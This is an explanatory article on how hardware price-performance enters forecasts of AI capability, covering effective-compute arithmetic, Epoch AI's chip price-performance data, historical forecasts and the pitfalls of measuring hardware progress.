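# Hardware progress as a separate input in forecasts of AI capability

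## How computing power enters forecasts of AI capability

Forecasts of AI capability estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will be able to do a particular thing. Many start from computing power, or "compute", because over the past decade developers have made AI systems more capable largely by training them with more of it. Total compute grows because developers spend more money and because each dollar buys more computing than it did a year earlier. The second cause is hardware progress. A forecaster can extrapolate total compute directly or give each cause its own growth rate.

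Training is the stage in which a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside an AI system until its outputs fit the training data. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a system. In 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases on AI development, estimated training compute at 3 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (released in 2020), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023). In a later summary, Epoch AI put Grok 4, the largest training run then known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

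Compute appeals to forecasters partly because it has grown steadily. In the 2024 article, Epoch AI projected compute forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP for the month of GPT-4's release and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra's, while 5× a year gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. The actual figures for both systems fall between these projections. This is a weaker test than it seems, because the data used to estimate the 4× to 5× rate included both systems. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have had a range of 3× to 7× a year.

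Epoch also attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. A forecast based only on FLOP will miss the causes of the remaining third.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms are the main factor that a raw count of FLOP leaves out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives the standard example. In 2012, a program called AlexNet set a record on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. The number of FLOP needed to train a system to AlexNet's score has since fallen by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, reaching the same score two years later takes about a ninth as many FLOP.

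Algorithmic efficiency measures how little physical compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP that uses methods three times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 3 × 10^26 effective FLOP. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies training compute by the same factor, written A, to get effective compute.

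Physical compute is itself a product, of the dollars a developer spends and the operations each dollar buys. Putting the pieces together:

**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

This identity is true by definition, but a forecaster can still be wrong about how each factor will change. Buying more chips or running them for longer increases spending. A chip that does more work for its price raises FLOP per dollar. A training method that reaches the same score in fewer operations raises algorithmic efficiency.

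Chip prices and specifications give FLOP/s per dollar, but the middle term is FLOP per dollar. Converting one to the other means multiplying by the time the chip spends working and by the fraction of full speed it sustains, since chips never run at full speed. For example, an imaginary chip that costs $25,000 and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for four years performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP over its life, or 2 × 10^18 per dollar of its price. If working life and the fraction of full speed stay the same from one generation of chips to the next, the two measures grow at the same rate. The example below assumes that both stay the same.

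### Adding up the growth rates

Because the three factors multiply, so do their yearly growth rates. Multiplication is awkward if the question is how much each factor contributes, and logarithms remove the difficulty, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(effective compute) = log(spending) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

In base-ten logarithms, the unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), which is a factor of ten. Growth of 10× a year is 1 OOM a year, and growth of 3.5× a year is 0.54 OOMs a year, because 10^0.54 is about 3.5.

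Most of the numbers in this worked example come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. Training costs grow 3.5× a year. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, a trend Epoch AI fitted to chip sales from 2023 to 2025. The example uses 3× a year for algorithms, a figure that *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) takes from an earlier version of the dashboard.

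| Factor | Growth per year | OOM per year | Share of growth in physical compute | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training spending | 3.5× | 0.54 | 76% | 46% |
| Computing per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 24% | 15% |
| Physical compute (the two above) | 5.2× | 0.72 | 100% | 60% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | – | 40% |
| Effective compute | 15.6× | 1.19 | – | 100% |

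(Small mismatches in the sums come from rounding.)

The growth rates for spending and hardware multiply to 5.2× a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate of growth in training compute, which is based on the FLOP used to train each leading language model. Its summary gives 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Hardware accounts for about 0.17 of the 0.72 OOM by which physical compute grows each year, or 24%, and about 15% of the growth in effective compute.

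Shares are counted in logarithms because spending and computing per dollar multiply, while their logarithms add. Over five years at these rates, spending grows 525-fold and computing per dollar 7.3-fold, so physical compute grows about 3,900-fold. In OOMs, the five-year totals are 2.72 for spending and 0.87 for computing per dollar, so hardware's share is 24%, the same as over one year. The share describes growth rates, and a small share can still be a large effect. Without the hardware improvement, a developer with the same budget would end the five years with about a seventh of the compute.

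The example only illustrates the arithmetic, and its close match with the measured 5× should be given little weight because the series cover different periods. Epoch's figure for training compute starts in 2020, its figure for chips starts in 2023, and the estimates of algorithmic progress behind the 3× go back further. The spending figure, at least, looks current. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported on 18 November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, although those totals include much besides training.

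Other estimates of the inputs give somewhat different shares. The older dashboard listed hardware growth at 1.37× a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites about 1.3×. If spending still grew 3.5× a year, hardware would account for 20% of growth in physical compute at the first rate and 17% at the second. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11.25× a year, which they round down to 10× to be conservative. Their three rates put hardware's share of growth in effective compute at about 17%.

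In a separate analysis, Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into faster chips (1.41× a year), more chips per run (1.69×) and longer runs (1.53×), and calculated each factor's share by the same logarithmic method. Faster chips account for about 27% of the growth. This is close to the earlier 24%, but it measures something different, because this split doesn't include prices and a chip can get faster by getting more expensive.

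### Inputs, parameters and random draws

A forecasting model is a set of formulas that turns some numbers into others. Its inputs are the quantities a user supplies, such as this year's spending on the largest training run. Its parameters are the constants in the formulas, such as a growth rate of 1.49×. Its output might be effective compute in 2030. People use "input" and "parameter" loosely, and some authors would call a growth rate an input.

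Forecasters then have to convert effective compute into capability. Some set a threshold, an amount of effective compute at which they expect a certain capability to appear, and estimate the year when somebody will be able to afford it. Others use a continuous function, such as the one *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes between effective training compute and time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

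Since nobody knows the parameters exactly, modellers often replace each one with a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws one value at random from each distribution, runs the model, stores the result, and repeats this many times. The fraction of runs in which an event happens is the model's probability for that event. Suppose spending growth could be anywhere from 3× to 4× a year and hardware growth from 1.36× to 1.66×, which is Epoch's 90% interval for the chip trend. A draw at the low end gives 3 × 1.36 × 3, or about 12× a year of effective compute, and a draw at the high end gives 4 × 1.66 × 3, or about 20×. After five years, the two runs differ by a factor of about eleven.

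The distributions can rest on data or on somebody's judgement. For a model of how much compute advanced AI would need, Epoch AI had to estimate how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from machine-written text. Guided by an internal poll, its researchers chose a lognormal distribution, which is symmetric in ratios rather than differences, with a median of 53.1. The 15th and 85th percentiles, 9.84 and 290, each differ from the median by a factor of about 5.4. The researchers called this perhaps the most subjective of their parameters. The results of a Monte Carlo simulation depend on such guesses, and running it more times does not make the guesses more accurate.

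*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. Progress accelerates in 49% of draws, but Tadepalli considers the sources of uncertainty a more useful finding than that figure. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve only 24%. The acceleration never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

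Hardware progress cannot appear in that ranking because Tadepalli holds physical compute fixed, reasoning that it is unlikely to respond within the short period in question. (Effective compute also has a different meaning in this model, since it includes inference, the computing that runs finished AI systems, but not training.) A simulation can only rank uncertainties that its author has modeled as separate quantities. A forecaster who extrapolates total compute with a single growth rate can learn how much that rate matters, but cannot separate the effect of chips from that of budgets.

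### From hardware alone to several inputs

In early forecasts of AI capability, the price of computing was the only input that changed over time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes many of these forecasts as starting from the long and fairly smooth fall in that price and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Forecasters used the two to estimate when as much computation as the brain performs would become affordable.

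In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The human retina seems to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one to imitate a single human when humans were plentiful. Machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which would happen in the 2020s if the trend of the time continued.

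Moravec fixed spending at $1,000, so all growth in computing power in his forecast came from more computing per dollar. He did not project algorithmic progress separately because, in his account, AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better machines.

Moravec's forecast held spending constant at $1,000, but his earlier estimates had assumed other amounts. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls estimating in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach the necessary power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach it in about 20 years, and by the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to do so by 2020 or 2030. Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, thought somebody would build a human-level machine once it cost about $1 million. That is 1,000 times Moravec's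 price, and because computing was then getting ten times cheaper roughly every four years, assuming the higher price makes the forecast date a bit over a decade earlier.

The best-known forecast of this type is in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), estimates the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second and projects that $1,000 will buy that much computing power around 2023. Kurzweil's larger argument also includes spending and software. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, world spending on computation rises from about $10^11 a year to $10^12 by 2030, which adds only a factor of ten. Kurzweil grants that hardware is not sufficient without software, but expects the software to arrive in time because brain science is advancing exponentially. AI Impacts objected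 that the argument never measures that progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware.

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked when somebody could afford to *train* an AI system with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, which depends on total FLOP, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a cheap machine could *run* something like a brain, which depends on speed. Cotra also changed the number of inputs. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the subject, describes the model as the product of three curves, for the price of computing, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. Each curve rises exponentially and then levels off. Computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years (about 1.32× a year) and flattens after six orders of magnitude, by 2100. Spending on a single training run can reach 1% of the largest economy's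 output. The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit of between one and five orders of magnitude. Cotra's median date was around 2050, though Cotra said the hardware curve was probably the least informed part of the model.

All three of Cotra's curves are exogenous inputs, set outside the model, so AI systems in it cannot change them. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, lets AI systems take over part of the research on software and hardware. This makes the price of computing partly endogenous, or determined within the model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors enter their own parameters for Davidson's model and includes a Monte Carlo analysis. *GATE* (2025), which also has an interactive version, covers more of the economics and connects investment, automation and growth with compute and algorithms.

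*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), credits models such as Cotra's and Davidson's with forcing their builders to state assumptions that others can examine. It also calls the models' sensitivity to parameters extreme. Modest changes to the biological estimates can shift Cotra's date by decades, and the output of Davidson's model depends mostly on how fast and how far AI takes over research tasks, both of which are highly uncertain.

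## What hardware progress is and how it is measured

The 1.49× a year in the worked example is growth in computing per dollar. People who write that chips are improving often mean something else, such as more transistors, higher speed or lower power use. These measures improve at different rates, and only computing per dollar belongs in the identity for effective compute.

### Candidate measures

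Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia dominates the market. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
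|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Peak speed, 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt (best GPU of each year) | 55% | 1.6 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |

(Prices are in the dollars of each year, with no adjustment for inflation. A 16-bit number is less precise than a 32-bit one, but a chip can process it faster.)

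The best-known description of hardware progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. It mostly describes density, the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Density is a poor guide to the speed of AI chips. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, while speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years. Chip area barely grew and clock speed hardly changed, so designers must have got more arithmetic out of each transistor.

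Peak speed per chip is the figure on the manufacturer's specification sheet. It leaves out price, and Nvidia's data centre GPUs have become about 15% more expensive each year. Dividing the annual growth factor for peak speed, 1.62, by the one for price, 1.15, gives annual growth in speed per dollar of 1.41 times. Peak speed also overstates the speed achieved in AI training, which Epoch AI put at 20% to 70% of the peak, depending on the size of the AI system and how developers split the work between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's figures assume a "boost" clock speed, which a chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot.

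Limited memory bandwidth is one cause of the gap between peak and achieved speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory, and when it is too low, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Bandwidth has grown much more slowly than speed, and bandwidth per dollar has grown by only 8% a year. For work limited by memory bandwidth, hardware progress has therefore been about a fifth of the 16-bit figure.

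Performance per watt matters most when a developer can afford more chips but cannot get the electricity to run them. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a slower rate than the 55% in the table. Either rate could be useful in a model where power is the binding limit, but both would be wrong for a model with a budget in dollars.

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. This total measures the growth of the industry rather than hardware progress, because it would double if buyers ordered twice as many of the same chip.

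### Epoch AI's price-performance study

The 1.49× rate comes from a 2026 study in which Epoch AI estimated how much computing the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The formula for each quarter is:

**performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

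Both sums run over all the chips on the market, so each chip counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it. "Performance" is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100, which accounted for most of the spending in 2023 and 2024, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

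The average over all chips rose from 5.6 × 10^11 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The average grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year after that, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The figures below come from adding up the study's chip-by-chip data for selected quarters.

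| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell chips | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Almost all of the growth comes from changes in which chips people bought. The study uses a single price for each chip over the whole period, except for the H100 line, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The score of the GB200, a Blackwell chip, therefore rises only because of inflation, from 1.72 to 1.76 during 2025.

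Three years also include only one full change of chip generation, so the growth rate depends considerably on how the trend is fitted. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That is also about 49% a year over nine years, although this comparison uses just two chips.

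The same data can be used to split growth in total computing power into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. From the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2024, spending grew 2.5× and performance per dollar 1.44×, so hardware progress accounted for 29% of the growth, measured in logarithms. Over the following year, spending grew 1.56× and performance per dollar 1.81×, which raised hardware's share to 57%. Hardware progress sped up while growth in the total slowed from 3.6× to 2.8×, so someone who looked only at the total could easily have concluded that hardware progress was slowing.

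The study has several limits, and most of them concern prices:

- Performance is the peak from the specification sheet, so the series misses any change in the fraction of it that software achieves.
- Most chips keep one price throughout. Real prices vary with the customer, the size of the order and the date, and later price cuts don't show up.
- Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips enter at the price customers pay, which includes the designer's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so theirs enter at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This flatters Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips.
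- The prices cover the chip or its module, and leave out the rest of the server, the network and the building.
- The quantities are chips sold, some of which are not yet running.

The sales figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus an assumed profit for Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, one revision of that model, which included a lower margin for Broadcom, raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36% and their total cost by only 3%. The revision therefore raised estimated TPU performance per dollar by about a third, although the hardware had not changed. The 36% to 66% interval does not cover errors of this type, since it comes from resampling the quarterly averages.

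### Why older estimates are lower

Earlier estimates mostly put growth nearer 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar rose 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. The familiar figure of about 1.3× a year comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, which looked at leading data centre chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss work by the economist Martin Baily and co-authors, who found that the price of a given amount of GPU speed fell about 24% a year, which is equivalent to speed per dollar rising about 32% a year.

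Number formats explain much of the disagreement. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold fall in price per FLOPS would take 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. Performance per dollar therefore grew by 14%, 26% or 58% a year, depending on the format, for the same industry over roughly the same years. The 470-GPU study used 32-bit speed, which was reasonable because it had 16-bit figures for only 91 GPUs. But AI developers were moving to 16 bits and below, and chip designers were concentrating their effort there.

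Studies differ in how they treat tensor cores, the circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch's older studies followed ordinary circuits and tensor cores as separate trends, so neither trend included the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues put them in one series because they share the limited space on a chip. They find that 16-bit speed per dollar grows 41% a year, compared with 30% under the older method. The combined series seems better for forecasting, since developers will use the fastest circuits on a chip that do the job.

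The measured rate also depends on how chips are weighted. In the 470-GPU dataset, a gaming card that no AI company bought counts as much as the most popular data centre chip. When Epoch AI looked only at 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time fell to 2.07 years, or growth of 40% a year. Epoch AI attributed part of this to laboratories choosing better GPUs, rather than to better technology, and recommended the slower rate. The 2026 study instead weights every chip by spending, so its result partly reflects buyers' choices.

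Estimates of hardware progress also differ in how they measure price. For the 30% estimate, Epoch AI took the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server, divided it by eight, and adjusted for inflation with an index of producer prices for the data industry. The 2026 study uses the price of the chip alone and the consumer price index. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, and left out about a third of their GPUs because they could not find reliable prices for them. Large customers negotiate privately, and Nvidia usually doesn't publish an official price.

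The measured rate also depends on the years chosen. Grace (2017) found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, a 78% yearly gain in computing per dollar, and that the pace had then slowed to ten times about every twelve years, or 21% a year. Grace called the data "a real mess" and warned that errors in it could be larger than several years of progress. The window from 2023 to 2025 ends just after a big new generation of chips arrived. For a model of what AI companies can afford, the sales-weighted 49% is the most relevant of these numbers, because it describes chips those companies bought at roughly the prices they paid. Its main weakness is that it covers only three years, while the older series cover fifteen or more.

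### When prices and technology come apart

Performance per dollar can change without any change in engineering. Suppose that a chipmaker cuts its profit margin. In Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the chip in question is a Blackwell GPU on which Nvidia makes a gross margin of about 80%. The price is therefore around $32,000, five times the cost of production. If Nvidia accepted a 60% margin, the price would fall to $16,000 and computing per dollar would double. That is as much as 1.7 years of hardware progress at the current rate, with no improvement in technology. (The $6,400 leaves out research and software, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia probably earns less than 80% in practice, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems.)

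Something like this may have happened already. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, a repost of an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI cut the total cost of its computing clusters by about 30% just by threatening to buy TPUs. That would give it about 43% more computing per dollar. The 2026 study would miss this gain because it uses one price for each Blackwell chip.

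Forecasters should count a margin cut as hardware progress when estimating what a budget will buy next year, but not when projecting the rate forward, because a company can only give up its margin once. Even selling the B200 at the cost of production would raise computing per dollar at most fivefold, or about four years' growth at 1.49× per year.

The average can rise when buyers switch between chips that are already on sale. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 on the study's scale and Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.33. Moving $10 billion of that quarter's spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e would have raised the average by 25%. Between the first and second quarters of 2023, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.87, even though Nvidia's H100 gave more performance per dollar than the A100 it replaced (0.80 against 0.63). The average fell because the H100 also took spending share from a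 group of other chips, including TPUs, that scored higher than either.

Much of the TPU's lead probably comes from the way the study prices it. If Nvidia charges five times its production cost and Broadcom's margin is 50% to 65%, as the *Changelog* states, then Google pays two to three times a TPU's production cost. Comparing both chips at production cost shrinks the v6e's lead from 2.5× to between 1.0× and 1.4×. This calculation is rough, since it applies the B200's margin to the GB300 and Broadcom's general margin to one chip. Google's saving is still real because it does pay the lower price, but an outside customer may pay more. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, and if those sales enter the series at market prices, the same chips will look less cost-effective.

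The question is becoming more important as TPU sales grow. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Some measures don't account for a switch from GPUs to TPUs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, includes only GPUs, at their launch prices.

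Gains from lower-precision numbers are harder to classify. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. A developer who moves training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore gets twice as many FLOP per dollar from the same chip, but the same number of bit-operations per dollar, which is the measure used in the 2026 study. The hardware has not improved. The gain comes from finding a way to train with coarser numbers without spoiling the result, which is an advance in algorithms.

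Hardware improves when a designer adds circuits that handle short numbers unusually well. Nvidia's H100 is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores as with 32-bit numbers on its ordinary circuits. Halving the bits alone would only double the speed. The more recent B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. When operations are multiplied by the number of bits, the 4-bit figure is 56% higher, so the chip's score depends on the number format used. The extra speed helps only developers whose training methods work with 4-bit numbers.

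The choice of number format can greatly affect measured progress, as "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, shows. In a 2024 version, Nvidia reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years by comparing 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the B200. The B200 figure also assumed that the chip could skip half the calculations because they involved zeros. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four and the skipped calculations for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%. This is still speed per chip and does not account for the B200's higher price.

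The 1.49× rate is growth in bit-operations per dollar, but training compute is usually counted in FLOP. Bit-operations per dollar and FLOP per dollar grow at the same rate only if the number format stays the same. If developers keep moving to shorter numbers, FLOP per dollar will grow faster than 1.49×. A forecaster whose model splits effective compute into three factors then has to decide whether to count the difference under hardware or under algorithms. It is easy to count it under both by mistake when the hardware and algorithm growth rates come from different studies.

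The last case, a memory shortage, is already happening. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, accounts for about 13%. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* reports the subsequent price increase, using figures from the research firm Counterpoint. IntuitionLabs reports that suppliers in the second half of 2026 spoke of a shortage that will last for years. According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices.

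The B200's memory costs about $2,900, so a 90% rise would add $2,600 if it applied in full to HBM. If Nvidia passed on exactly that amount, the chip's price would rise from $32,000 to $34,600 and performance per dollar would fall by 8%. If Nvidia instead kept its margin at 80%, the price would rise to $45,000 and performance per dollar would fall by 29%. The chip's performance would be unchanged in either case. The 2026 study's data end in 2025, so the 49% figure does not reflect the shortage.

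Rental price data do extend into 2026, and they show that prices have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of renting an H100 for a year had increased by 40%, and attributed this to a surge in demand for AI. GMT8 Press, citing the same index, puts the price at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar spent on renting H100s therefore bought 28% less computing in March than in October, even though the chip was by then more than three years old. The *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* by Sarı, updated in November 2026, shows the median price for GPUs of the H100's generation and the one before rising from $1.35 to $1.60 over two years. The median for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but the listings behind it change from month to month, so it does not track a fixed set of chips.

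A forecaster therefore has to choose between purchase prices and rental prices, and in 2026 that choice could determine whether the growth rate for a given chip is positive or negative. Purchase prices suit a company that builds its own data centres and keeps chips for years. Rental prices respond faster to shortages, so they are more useful for forecasting the next few months but are a noisier measure of technological progress.

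### Measuring the work that chips do

Several groups have started to measure what chips accomplish, in addition to their peak speed, mostly for inference. SemiAnalysis runs standard AI models on different systems and works out the cost of a million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, which uses a large Chinese model, shows that which chip is the better value depends on how quickly each user needs text, so no single price-performance figure for the two chips below could reproduce its results. At 63 tokens per second for each user, a GB300 system produces about twice as much per dollar as a B200. At 103 tokens per second, the older B200 produces 26% more per dollar than the GB300.

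Artificial Analysis counts how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while responding at an acceptable speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI reported the same month that the industry's capacity to run AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. Measuring only peak speed would have understated the improvement by a large amount, at least for running agents.

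A more radical option is to replace the single trend line with a separate model for each type of chip, with its own obstacles to improvement. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras make chips that keep their working memory on the processor, so external memory bandwidth, which limits GPUs, hardly matters for them. But GPUs and TPUs still do most AI computing, and separate models need more parameters than anybody can yet estimate from data. The inference measures are also too new to have a long history, and they describe running AI systems rather than training them. For the growth of training compute, performance per dollar remains the most usable measure, provided that the forecaster states the number format, price and weighting used.

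## Reasons for and against a separate hardware variable

Forecasters who name hardware, spending and algorithms as separate causes of growth often merge them again before they forecast anything. Genewein and colleagues defend extrapolation by pointing to the steadiness of each factor, then multiply the three into a single rate of about 10× a year. The merged rate works for as long as every factor keeps growing as it has. The case for keeping hardware apart is that this probably won't last, and it has four premises:

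1. Hardware, spending and algorithms have different causes and take different amounts of time to change.
2. They run into different ceilings.
3. Evidence about one of them shouldn't automatically change a forecaster's view of the others.
4. Policies often act on only one of them.

All four have exceptions, and some of the exceptions are large.

### Causes and lead times

Spending depends on companies and investors, computing per dollar depends on chip engineers and chipmakers' profit margins, and algorithmic efficiency depends on AI researchers. An early discussion thread on the forecasting site Metaculus took this separation quite far, arguing that forecasters could consider price-performance mostly in isolation from the demand for AI because the processes behind Moore's law were running long before AI companies wanted chips.

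The case for a separate hardware variable was more convincing when AI companies were minor customers. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, and chip companies now design their best products for AI companies. *GATE* has a separate term for hardware efficiency, but its growth depends on spending on hardware research. Hardware can therefore be a separate variable without having a fully separate cause, because a boom in AI spending can fund the research that later makes chips cheaper.

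Algorithms have a similar problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks past efficiency gains down into individual innovations. Only a couple of them, chiefly the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer that most language models now use, save a much larger fraction of the compute in larger training runs. These few account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. If that is right, part of the 3× a year that forecasters credit to algorithms comes from the growth of compute, and it would shrink if compute stopped growing.

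The claim about lead times is better supported. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer must wait for more computing power at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
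| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These delays limit how fast a developer can turn money into computing power. They have little bearing on how much computing each dollar buys, which changes mainly when a new generation of chips goes on sale. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's H100 was already selling in early 2023, and the first Blackwell chips appear in the last quarter of 2024. Algorithms can improve much faster than a developer's supply of computing power or the amount each dollar buys, since developers can use a better training method in their next run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out.

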